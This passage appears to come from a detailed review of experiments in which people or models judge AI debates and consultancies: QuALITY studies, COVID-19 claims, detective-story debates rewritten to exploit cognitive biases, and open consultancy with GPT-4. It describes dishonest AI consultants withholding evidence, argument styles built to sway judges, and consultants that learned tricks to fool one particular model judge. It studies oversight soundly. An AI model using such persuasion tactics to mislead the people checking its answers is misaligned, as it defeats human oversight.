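Judges could report any confidence from 5% to 95% in steps of five, except 50%. In debates they were underconfident, whereas Michael and colleagues' students had been overconfident. The calibration game and the cleaner questions may each have helped. The 95% limit also prevented the near-certain mistakes that had hurt the students most.

Judges were more accurate when they said they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues excluded the static debates in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the judgments remained, and 94% of those were correct. The judges must have been right about 77% of the time on the rest (own calculation). A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and send the others for further checking.

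Combining up to six judges' votes per question, weighted by confidence, also raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. But each judge had read a different debate, so the votes may have averaged out the debaters' mistakes more than the judges' own, a question Khan and colleagues leave open. A team that paid six people to read the same transcript might gain less.

Accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy, and the extra variation in consultancy came almost entirely from cases with dishonest consultants. This is weak evidence that debate makes the choice of judge less important, because each judge saw only about 11 dishonest consultants, compared with about 23 debates. If all the judges were equally able, luck alone would spread their scores by about 15 points with dishonest consultants and 7 points in debates (own calculation, assuming 60% and 88% accuracy).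 Some judges may well have been better at catching dishonest consultants, but the wider spread is weak evidence of that too.

### Why judges chose the wrong answer

The researchers read every transcript that had led to a mistake, along with the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. The percentages they report correspond to 57 debates and 104 consultancies (own calculation). The table lists the main causes of mistakes, and a single mistake could have several.

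| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent properly | 26% | not applicable |
| Right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Story only implied the right answer | 14% | 4% |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 5% | 3% |
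| Judge believed a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | not applicable | 14% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | not applicable | 74% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that better debaters would raise accuracy more than anything else, and the counts support this. Their judges misread or overlooked something important in about 14 debates, or 3% of those they judged. Michael and colleagues' students missed a clear argument in about 6% of theirs (own calculations). The two teams defined their categories differently, so the lower rate does not prove that the Pareto judges were more careful. But the Pareto judges, who were recruited for general reasoning and did not need debate experience, do not seem to have been noticeably less attentive than members of a university debate team.

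In consultancy, the main problem was again that dishonest consultants kept key evidence from the judge.

### People and models judging the same debates

People were 12 points more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo both without a transcript and after a debate, but they may still have learned more from the debates. If people knew a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest, they would score 60% without a transcript, and a debate would have to settle 70% of the remaining questions to bring them to 88%. GPT-4-Turbo was guessing on every question without a transcript, and the debates settled only about half of the questions for it (own calculations).

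The comparison is less fair in consultancy, where people led by more than 20 points. GPT-4-Turbo, the model judge, had also picked the most persuasive of each consultant's 16 arguments, so dishonest consultants were using arguments selected to fool it. People might have done worse against arguments selected to fool people.

GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident when it judged the same transcripts as people. It sometimes reversed its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, with more than 98% confidence both times. The order had little effect on people's choices once they had a transcript to read. GPT-4-Turbo also favored longer arguments, and it relied on unverified quotations until the researchers rewrote its instructions.

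People and models also seem to find different things persuasive. Model judges had rated Anthropic's Claude 2.1 a far more persuasive debater than OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, but when Khan and colleagues showed debates by both to people in January, the two debaters had very similar results. A model judge can therefore be a poor guide to which debaters would persuade people, even if it reaches the right answer fairly often.

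The human judges also worked on only one kind of task, QuALITY questions. Khan and colleagues had tried debate with model judges on ten other sets of questions, including MMLU, without hiding any text. On all but one, the judge did worse than a model that simply answered the question. The human judges' 88% doesn't show how people would do on the sets where debate had failed to help models.

### Model judges in later studies

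Kenton and colleagues used only models as judges, and several later teams did the same. Cost is one obvious reason. At the Pareto rate of $35 an hour, a nine-minute human judgment costs over $5. Arnesen, Rein and Michael needed about 10,000 judgments for each round of training their debaters (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). Human judges would have cost them roughly $50,000 per round (own calculation), though people might have judged their debates faster because they were shorter.

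Arnesen and colleagues used people's judgments indirectly, by training GPT-4-Turbo to imitate the human judges of the two previous studies. The training data was 1,611 transcripts, each with a judge's verdict and confidence. About a tenth of the verdicts were wrong, and they left them in. Before training, the model chose the consultant's answer 72% of the time. Afterwards it was more accurate and much better calibrated.

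They then trained a small language model to win debates before this judge. As the debaters improved, the judge's accuracy rose by four points. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such gain. They did not show the new debates to people, so the result applies to human judges only if the model still judges as people would when the arguments differ from those it was trained on.

Arnesen and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o, judge the same contests. It agreed almost perfectly with the original judge on which versions of the debater were most persuasive (a correlation of 0.98), but much less on the consultants (0.51). The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked on one particular judge, so there is some reason to doubt that results from a model judge would hold for people. The debaters' skills did carry over to another model, which makes it more plausible that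 they would carry over to people, but only a human trial could show whether they do.

*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compares people and models more directly, but on a different task, rating the quality of debate speeches. Some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. This agreement is some evidence that a model can stand in for a person, but the two could still believe different false arguments. In the debates in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the judge was again a model, and more capable models made better judges. This doesn't show that more capable people also make better judges, and researchers can change people's ability only by hiring or training.

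Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate as a way to label answers for training. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model, from which nothing was hidden, then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers tried five pairings of strong and weak models and scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Compared with open consultancy, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

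Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the pairings where debate did not help, Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 82% of those from consultancies but only 31% of those from debates. In the debates, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. People may well do the same, particularly if they are tired or paid by the task, but the study had no human judges.

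The judge's instructions also affected the scores. Elasky and colleagues examined this most closely in one pairing, where they removed four passages that told the judge to be sceptical and to work through an example. The consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while the debate score barely changed, which halved debate's advantage. If human judges are anywhere near as sensitive to wording, the unpublished instructions to the Pareto judges could have affected the gap between debate and consultancy.

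Both teams also found that later rounds added little. Arnesen and colleagues' judge was as accurate after one round as after two, and Elasky and colleagues traced nearly all of the benefit to the critic's opening statement. Shortening debates for people on this basis would be risky. The Pareto judges said they did not usually decide after one round, and some of their mistakes came from debates in which the honest side failed to answer its opponent. Khan and colleagues gave people all three rounds every time, so they could not measure how much the second and third helped.

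## Online participants chosen for their beliefs or tested for bias

The judges in the QuALITY studies had no reason to care which answer was right, since few people have firm views about the motives of characters in old science fiction stories. These studies are therefore poor evidence about the kind of judge Irving and Askell worried about, who clings to a mistaken belief while a dishonest debater reinforces it. Two later teams recruited judges on Prolific to look for such weaknesses. One chose people by their opinions about COVID-19 and had each judge a series of claims. The other hired 400 people to judge one debate each, and rewrote most of the debates to exploit common errors of judgment.

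### Finding mainstream and sceptical judges

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 Prolific users in the United States who spoke fluent English and had told the platform whether they supported or opposed COVID-19 vaccines. The survey covered their backgrounds and their views on vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. The researchers counted respondents as sceptical if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

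| Stage | People | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 650 | Stated view on vaccines, fluent English, US residence |
| Shortlist | 158 | Clear and consistent answers, demographic balance |
| Consultancy | 68 | Thorough answers and enough time spent on them |
| Debate | 51 | Thoughtful engagement and well-explained reasoning |

Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical. The survey took a median of nine and a half minutes and paid about $16 an hour. Including Prolific's fees, it cost $1,973, or $29 per judge selected (own calculation), before any judging began. Rahman and colleagues report no separate rate for judging and no bonus for correct answers.

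Only about one person in ten passed the screening. Rahman and colleagues selected for clear and thorough answers as well as for beliefs, so their sceptics were people who would write carefully about their views for a stranger, and they may judge arguments differently from sceptics in general.

### Eleven minutes with GPT-4o

The judges worked on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific articles. The claims ranged from politically charged ones, such as that the drug hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients, to ones that were not, such as that flight has allowed bats to evolve protection against viruses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, helped select the claims and matched them to the survey questions each judge had answered.

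The judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, as either the consultant or both debaters. The judge could question the model and had to write at least 50 characters each round. At the end, the judge answered again, gave a new confidence and explained the decision. Each session took about 11 minutes. GPT-4o could cite both reliable and misleading web pages, but the judge saw only its arguments.

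Rahman and colleagues kept 448 consultancies and 448 debates after removing incomplete and suspiciously quick sessions. Judges contributed an average of 6.6 consultancies each, and those who went on to debates contributed an average of 8.8 debates.

| Judges | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
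| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |

Overall, judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The advantage was 15 points for mainstream judges and 5 for sceptical ones, and the second figure was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups, so the difference came from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate.

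The reason seems to be that sceptics were harder to mislead. When the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with it in 71% of sessions and sceptical judges in 53%. When it was right, the figures were 86% and 82% (own calculations from the published counts). People who distrust health authorities may also be slow to trust a chatbot, which would protect them from a misleading one. But the difference between the groups could also be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate's advantage depended on belief and got a p-value of 0.13.

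The judges' beliefs also mattered less than the way they were recruited might suggest. Before any help, the two groups were within about four points of each other, presumably because opinions about vaccines have little bearing on questions about bats. The judges weren't especially stubborn either. In consultancy, they gave up a correct answer in about half of the sessions in which the consultant argued against it. Debate helped people with opposing views of the pandemic, but the study only mildly tested whether debate can correct a belief that someone is determined to keep.

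Rahman and colleagues assessed the judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always reports 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. After a consultancy, a supervisor would therefore have done better to give every verdict a 50% chance of being right than to rely on the judges' stated confidence. After a debate, their stated confidence was only slightly more useful than a constant 50%.

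### Consultancy first, then debate for the best judges

Rahman and colleagues' flowchart shows consultancy and debate side by side, but their description of recruitment puts consultancy first. All 68 judges did consultancies. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, using measures of performance that favoured thoughtful engagement and good explanations. The debate judges had therefore already practised questioning GPT-4o.

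This could make one of two equally good methods look better, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 51 of the 68 judges are careful and get 70% of claims right with either method, while the other 17 are careless and get 50%. Everyone does consultancy, so the average there is 65%. Only the careful judges go on to debate, where the average is 70%, so debate looks five points better. If practice adds another three points, debate looks eight points better.

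However, selection alone probably can't explain the real result. If everyone judges the same number of claims, dropping a quarter of the judges produces a gap equal to a quarter of the difference in accuracy between the remaining judges and the dropped ones. A ten-point gap would need a 40-point difference, with the dropped judges right only 30% of the time in consultancy. Judges should score about 50% even if they believe every consultant. If the 17 dropped judges scored 50%, selection would account for about three of the ten points (own calculations).

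That leaves about seven points to be explained by practice and by debate itself. Parrish and colleagues' crowdworkers gained about four points from practice, but they had done at least 50 tasks and learned the answer after each one. Rahman and colleagues' judges had done six or seven consultancies on average, and each session, as the study describes it, ended with the judge's own explanation rather than the correct answer. Practice could have taught them how GPT-4o argues, but probably not which of its arguments had been false, so a seven-point gain from practice alone seems unlikely.

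The judges' starting accuracy is a partial check. It was 63.2% in the debate sessions and 61.4% in the consultancies, so the debate judges began only slightly ahead. Measuring each method by the change from its own starting point reduces debate's advantage from ten points to about eight. The check is only partial because starting accuracy measures what judges knew about COVID-19, while Rahman and colleagues had selected the debate judges for how they engaged with arguments, which affects their accuracy only once the arguments begin.

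Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies would remove the effect of selection, but not of practice. Rahman and colleagues fitted statistical models that allow for differences between judges, but the results they report from these models concern the two belief groups, not the overall advantage of debate. They say that their judges do not represent the US population, that all the claims were simply true or false, and that other subjects might give different results. They do not mention the order of the two methods as a limitation. Starting half of the judges on debates, and keeping all 68 for both methods, would have dealt with both practice and selection at little extra cost.

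In the published version of the study, Rahman and colleagues added human judges for claims about climate change. They reported an advantage for debate of 4 to 10% across the two subjects. The 10% figure is for COVID-19, so the climate advantage was presumably about four points. The order of the sessions could much more easily explain a gap that small. If the climate judges also did consultancy first and only the best continued, selection and a little practice could account for the whole gap. If the researchers instead randomly assigned judges to the two methods, four points would be a more trustworthy estimate of what debate adds than the ten points for COVID-19.

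### Model judges with human profiles

Rahman and colleagues also had language models judge COVID-19 claims. These judges had no practice sessions and nobody dropped the worst of them, so the order could not have affected their results. All of them were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by 19 points in the case of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. These results are the best evidence in the study that debate itself produced some of the human advantage, provided people and models respond to debate in similar ways.

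For some of the model judges, the researchers told GPT-4o to judge as if it were a real participant, with the age, gender, education, income, religion, political stance and beliefs about COVID-19 from that person's survey. In one version, the debaters also saw this profile and could adapt their arguments to it.

| Judge of the debate | Right |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
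| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona-based judges could be useful for supervising advanced models. They may be, but the study did not compare them with human judges on equal terms. GPT-4o was both debater and judge, so as a judge it had the same knowledge of COVID-19 as the debaters, apart from the web pages it had no access to, while the human judges had less expertise than the debaters.

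The personas also did little to make the model judge debates like the people they matched. With a persona, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the person on 66% of debates, compared with 68% without one. The study treats 50% as the agreement expected by chance, which is too low. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes are unrelated, because they will often both be right. If one is right 78.5% of the time, they will agree on about 61% (own calculations). Accuracy alone could therefore explain most of the agreement in debates.

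In consultancy, the personas had a clearer effect, raising agreement from 52% to 65%. But a team that wants to know how sceptical people will react to an argument would still have to ask sceptical people. The persona judges' higher accuracy is a reason for caution, because judges that faithfully imitate people who are right 70% of the time should also be right about 70% of the time.

### Four hundred people and four mysteries

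In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) at Brown University tested whether a debater can gain votes from ordinary participants through the style of an argument, whichever side is right. They did not select participants for their opinions.

They recruited fluent English speakers on Prolific with a 100% approval rate, and paid them $4.50 for a task they expected to take 15 minutes, or $18 an hour. A correct verdict earned another 50 cents, so a judge who was right 70% of the time could expect only 10 cents more than one who guessed between two suspects.

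The procedure did more than the bonus to keep participants from rushing. They first passed a check that they understood the task, then judged a practice debate and were told immediately whether they were right. In the main debate, they had to read the turns in order, and each turn stayed on the screen for a minimum time before they could mark it as read. They could not give a verdict until they had marked every turn. They had little to gain from deciding quickly, unlike Parrish and colleagues' crowdworkers, who could raise their hourly pay that way.

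Of the 400 people who finished, Liu and colleagues excluded 31 who had failed a question about the story or read faster than 400 words a minute. With bonuses, each of the remaining 369 verdicts cost a little over $5 before Prolific's fees (own calculation). Judgments from Khan and colleagues' Pareto annotators cost about the same, even though those annotators earned more per hour, because each of Liu and colleagues' participants gave only one verdict and needed instructions, a practice round and questionnaires to do so.

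The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a high school's star quarterback disappears the day before a big game. His mother, afraid he would be injured, has locked him in a room at home. One debater accuses her and the other argues that the boy staged his own disappearance. The judge hasn't read the story and knows only the facts the debaters choose to present. To make the task harder, Liu and colleagues used as the second suspect the innocent character whom readers of the original mystery had suspected most often.

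Each debate had six turns, all written by language models. Each side gave background, then made its accusations, then replied to the other. Neither side was allowed to invent facts.

### Rewriting one side of a debate

Liu and colleagues first produced a plain version of the debate for each story. They then rewrote the accusation and reply of one side in a style meant to exploit one of four tendencies:

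- Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first information one receives.
- Verbosity bias is taking a longer argument for a better one.
- Fallacy oversight is accepting faulty logic, such as a false choice between two options.
- Pro-jargon bias is treating technical language as a sign of expertise.

The researchers left out confirmation bias because it is hard to create through the text of a debate alone. Recchia and colleagues studied that bias in people who had done their own web research. For each combination of story and tendency, the researchers made two versions of the debate that favoured the side accusing the culprit and two that favoured the side accusing the innocent suspect. With the four plain debates, the total was 68. They assigned debates to participants on a fixed schedule, so no participant's performance could affect who read which debate.

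The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (p = 0.002, 95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). The side that spoke first won 67% of the votes when the researchers had rewritten its own arguments and 50% when they had rewritten its opponent's. The effect is half of this difference, which is the average gain for a side when its own arguments are rewritten.

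The estimates for the four tendencies ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them were well within what chance would produce. The study is good evidence that the rewriting worked overall, but it doesn't show which style is the most dangerous. The verbosity result is also hard to interpret because the longer versions contained an extra supporting reason, and a judge swayed by that reason was not necessarily making a mistake.

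Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had moved at least one of six language models towards the rewritten side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations that had already worked on a model, and clumsier ones would probably have a smaller effect. A debater trained to win could find more effective manipulations, but the study did not examine what training would produce.

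A more serious limitation is that the other debater could not respond to the manipulation. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side, they left the opponent's turns as they had been in the plain debate. Debate relies on opponents to expose such tricks, so the result shows only that people are susceptible to these styles when nobody points them out. The effect could be smaller in a live debate, although an opponent who spends a turn attacking jargon has less room for evidence.

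### Accuracy near chance, and a possible advantage for speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The average is about 52%, hardly better than guessing between two suspects. No group judged the cases without a debate, so it's unclear whether the debates failed to help or the judges would have done worse without them. The second is quite plausible, because the innocent suspects were tempting to accuse.

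Liu and colleagues interpret the 22-point difference as a strong effect of speaking order, but this is uncertain because the order was fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser went first in two stories and second in the other two, and the culprits in the first pair may have looked guiltier. The first speaker did win about 60% of the votes in both pairs (own calculation), which is consistent with an advantage for going first, but four stories are too few to rule out coincidence. The main result does not have this problem, because the researchers rewrote each side in every story.

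After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias in the debate. Of those who had read a rewritten debate, 30% correctly identified the rewritten side, and only 11% identified the type of bias. Of those who identified the side, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of everyone else. Noticing a manipulation may help people resist it, but because the questions came after the vote, people may also have been more willing to call an argument biased once they had rejected it.

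Liu and colleagues also read the explanations that 242 participants chose to write. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who wrote about other things, such as motive or opportunity. In the quarterback story, for example, the mother says her son left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but the lunch is in his school locker. Telling judges to look for clues like this might help with detective stories, which authors often build around one revealing object, but the equivalent for a disputed medical claim is less obvious.

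### One verdict each or many

Liu and colleagues' participants had only one practice debate before the task, so they could not get used to a debater's style or carry habits over from another method, as Rahman and colleagues' judges could. One-time judges are well suited to a study of first reactions to manipulation, because someone who had read five jargon-filled arguments in a row would probably start to question the jargon.

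But one verdict per person is not enough to tell whether the 8.6-point shift came from nearly everyone being slightly susceptible or from a small group being very susceptible. That would take several verdicts from each person, with the manipulation on different sides. The difference matters to a company hiring raters, because if only a few people are easily swayed, a screening test could remove them.

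Using the same judges repeatedly also lets researchers follow them as conditions change. Rahman and colleagues could see how often sceptics resisted a consultant who was wrong and how often they accepted one who was right. But judges change as they work, and researchers can be tempted to keep only the good ones. Selecting judges this way is a sensible way to build a team of raters, and Khan and colleagues did it before their main test began, but it is a problem when it happens between the two conditions a study is comparing.

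Neither study's participants represent the general public very well. Rahman and colleagues kept a tenth of the people they surveyed, and Liu and colleagues accepted only people who had never had work rejected on Prolific. Both groups were still closer to ordinary people than the New York University debaters were. They had little preparation and were much less accurate than the debaters or the Pareto annotators, although the questions differed too much to compare the groups fairly.

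It is still unclear whether experience makes trained staff judges more resistant to manipulation or only more confident. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists and scoring rubrics. Researchers have proposed these tools for courtroom judges, and competitive debating already uses them. A judge might have to assess each side's evidence, logic and rebuttals before choosing a winner. A study with one-time participants could test whether such a checklist helps on first use, but testing whether it still helps after fifty debates, when filling it in has become routine, would require repeat judges.

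## Judges without the subject knowledge, facing stronger models

Liu and colleagues' judges were at a disadvantage because they hadn't read the detective stories, which an hour's reading would have fixed. But someone with no legal training can read a whole question about the law of evidence and still not know the answer. Recchia and colleagues recruited people who lacked the relevant knowledge for questions about law, medicine and an invented language. A group at New York University did the same for computer code, with people who cannot program. Neither team found that its method helped, though for quite different reasons.

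### What a judge must add to an accurate adviser

In ordinary consultancy, the adviser is wrong half the time, so a judge with even a little skill at spotting false answers will score better than one who accepts every answer. Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy, with models that were right on exactly 75% of the questions, and told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. A participant who accepted every answer would score 75%, so an oversight method is worth using only if participants score higher than that with it.

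Suppose the adviser is right on a share *m* of two-answer questions. The judge rejects a share *c* of the adviser's wrong answers and a share *d* of its right ones. Then

accuracy = *m*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *m*)*c*

This is higher than *m* only if *c*/*d* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). If the adviser is right half the time, the judge only has to reject wrong answers more often than right ones. The better the adviser, the harder it is for the judge to improve on it, because there are more right answers to reject by mistake and fewer wrong ones to catch. The table shows how many wrong answers a judge must catch if they also reject 5% of the right ones (own calculations).

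| Adviser is right | Score from always agreeing | Wrong answers the judge must catch to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | more than 5% |
| 75% | 75% | more than 15% |
| 90% | 90% | more than 45% |
| 95% | 95% | more than 95% |
| 99% | 99% | impossible |

Michael and colleagues' students caught about 60% of dishonest human consultants and disbelieved about 12% of honest ones. The same rates would give 81% accuracy with an adviser who was right 75% of the time, six points better than always agreeing, and 85% with one who was right 90% of the time, five points worse (own calculations). The students would probably have rejected fewer answers if they had known the adviser was that reliable, but they would then have caught fewer mistakes.

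Open consultancy is also closer to how people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed system is often someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which the model has usually chosen itself. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model.

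### Four questions and a conversation with GPT-3.5

For their first experiment, which the published version calls preliminary, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people in Britain through Prolific. Participants needed an approval rate of at least 97% and a desktop or laptop computer. The researchers had planned to prefer people who had taken an earlier reasoning test and reported no professional experience of medicine or law and no knowledge of Lojban, an invented language. Too few of these people returned, so the researchers dropped these criteria after a pilot with 20 people. A nurse or a solicitor could therefore have taken part, but participants were right only 55% of the time before getting help, so most evidently knew very little about the subjects.

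The tutorial took a median of 18 minutes and included comprehension questions. It described tactics that Bowman and colleagues' contractors had found useful, such as resetting the conversation. The researchers replaced anyone who missed more than three comprehension questions or averaged less than two minutes per question in the main task. Participants received £18.16 for work that typically took a little over an hour, or about £17 an hour (own calculation).

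Each participant answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. For each question, they gave a first opinion, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then answered again. They could not consult any other source. Half of them also read an argument by the model for each of the two answers beforehand, in effect a single-round debate.

| | Right |
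|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People after questioning the model | 69% |
| The same, after also reading an argument for each answer | 73% |
| Always accepting the model's original answer | 75% |

Participants without the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone. Those with the arguments did not perform significantly differently from the model, and their accuracy did not improve significantly more than the other group's. They did do better on the questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

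Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. Participants must also have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. The ratio of the first rate to the second is roughly two to one, and under the formula they needed three to one. If the model had been wrong half the time, the same rates would have given about 60% accuracy (own calculations), and the experiment would have looked like a modest success.

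Even the 38% overstates the participants' ability. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, participants had noticed contradictions in the model's replies or used the replies to work out the answer. That took skill from people with no training in the subject, but a model whose false claims were consistent would leave fewer contradictions to find.

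The researchers also tested a £6 bonus, which they mentioned to only half of the participants. To earn it, a participant's way of questioning had to raise GPT-3.5's accuracy by at least ten percentage points when the model later imitated it on 72 other questions. Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference to accuracy, and nobody earned it, although one person's unusually long conversations brought the model to 84.9%. This is weak evidence about paying for correct answers, because the bonus was small, would have arrived a month or two later, and depended on something participants could hardly predict.

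### Freelancers with a search engine

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues wanted people who would make more effort. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain through Upwork who had already completed a miniature version of the task. A project manager or the lead researcher had judged their work prompt, committed and cooperative. The screening was imperfect, because the terms allowed substitutes and at least one participant handed the job to someone else.

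Among the participants and a further ten people who worked without the AI, 107 reported their education, and 88 of those had at least a bachelor's degree. Sixteen people reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine and ten in law, but neither background was significantly related to how much probability participants gave the correct answer.

Everyone answered the same 48 questions over several weeks. The legal and surgical ones came from exam and teaching materials. The researchers reworded them and added irrelevant details so that a search would not turn up the original, and experts checked that each still had a clear answer. A Lojban expert wrote the translation questions. In one, the sentence to translate is "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two answers differ only in whether the verb means weeping or crying out.

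Participants gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second opinion. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without any other AI system, and recorded their screens. Half also received six research questions from GPT-4, such as what each of two Lojban verbs means, each with a note on its importance. The other half, the control group, had only GPT-4's answer.

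The pay was $17.50 per question, or $35 an hour if research and paperwork took half an hour altogether (own calculation). Khan and colleagues' Pareto judges earned the same hourly rate. The first 67 people could also earn $100 for summarising their reasoning on every question. The researchers then decided that the instructions and incentives were inadequate. They paid the other 39 people $20 to read new instructions and offered them $15 for each correct answer, probably the largest accuracy bonus in any of these studies.

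| | Control group | With research questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 67 people, no accuracy bonus | 74% | 72% | 0.027 |
| Other 39 people, $15 per correct answer | 74% | 75% | 0.54 |
| Everyone | 74% | 73% | 0.19 |

The research questions did not help. Recchia and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a gain of about eight points, but scores varied so little that the standard error on the overall difference was only about one point (own calculation). Even a three-point gain is therefore unlikely, at least on these 48 questions. Among the first 67 people, the research questions seem to have done slight harm.

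That harm disappeared in the second group, but the bonus may not be the reason. The second group's instructions also let people stop once they felt further searching was pointless, while the first group had to spend any leftover time checking the AI's claims. The control group scored 74% with or without the bonus, so there is no sign that paying $15 per correct answer improved ordinary research.

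The bonus also rewarded independent checking less than its size suggests. A judge who always agreed with GPT-4 would earn an average of $11.25 per question from it, and one who was always right would earn $15. The reward for catching all the AI's mistakes was therefore at most $3.75 per question (own calculation). A bonus paid only for correctly rejecting the AI's answer, with a penalty for rejecting it wrongly, would have directly rewarded the checking the researchers needed.

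### More research, more confidence

Participants moved towards GPT-4's answer after reading it, and became even more confident in it after 20 minutes of research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. They think people took support for any one of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion.

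Participants' explanations fit this account. Many grew more confident when they found nothing that contradicted the AI. One person who had struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

A judge who checks an AI's answer and finds nothing wrong should become a little more confident in it. Suppose a judge is 75% sure of the answer, and that 20 minutes of research turns up an apparent flaw in 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A judge who finds no flaw should now be 79% sure, and one who finds a flaw should be 50% sure. When the answer is wrong, 70% of judges would become more confident and 30% much less confident, and their average confidence would fall from 75% to 71% (own calculation). Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers on average, so they were giving too much weight to what they found.

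Another possible explanation lies in the questions. GPT-4 got only 12 of the 48 wrong, and online sources may mislead people on those 12 in the same way they misled the model. Participants' research did have some value, since their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

As a rough comparison, the ten people who worked without the AI used only web searches and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Web search had therefore closed most of the expertise gap. This made GPT-4's answer less useful than it sounds, because combining two sources that are each right three quarters of the time improves accuracy only if the judge can tell which to believe when they disagree.

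The ten also differed from one another far more than the people who had seen the AI's answer. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them. If the AI's answer had no effect, the chance that the two best scorers out of 116 would both be in this group of ten is under 1% (own calculation). The researchers had not assigned people to the group at random, and a pattern noticed afterwards deserves less weight than one predicted in advance. Still, seeing the AI's answer may raise weak judges' scores and lower strong judges' scores towards the AI's. Scores in the control group had a standard deviation of only four points, less than the six expected by chance if each person had an independent 74% chance of answering each question correctly (own calculation). Scores bunch together when people give the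 same answers to the same questions, as they would if most of them followed the AI.

Recchia and colleagues tried to teach GPT-4o to work like the best researchers by training it on records of 72 searches by the two top performers. This worked no better than simply asking it the questions.

### Weak guidance or weak judges

Many of the research questions were poor. For each of GPT-4's 12 wrong answers, an expert assessed whether each of the six research questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth. Only 39% of the questions would, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. For Lojban, 4 out of 18 would (own calculation from the published ratings). A participant who worked through the list would have spent much of the 20 minutes on unhelpful questions, which could explain why the first group did slightly worse with the list.

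So the lack of benefit is mainly evidence against this kind of guidance from this model. Testing whether people can use good guidance would require better questions. The rise in confidence is stronger evidence about the participants, because it appeared in both groups, including the one that never saw the research questions. Careful selection, long hours and good pay did not prevent it. Recchia and colleagues add that the rise might be weaker with expert judges or a stronger method, and that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

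Neither experiment tested debate with several rounds, the obvious stronger method. Recchia also co-authored *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

### Non-programmers judging computer code

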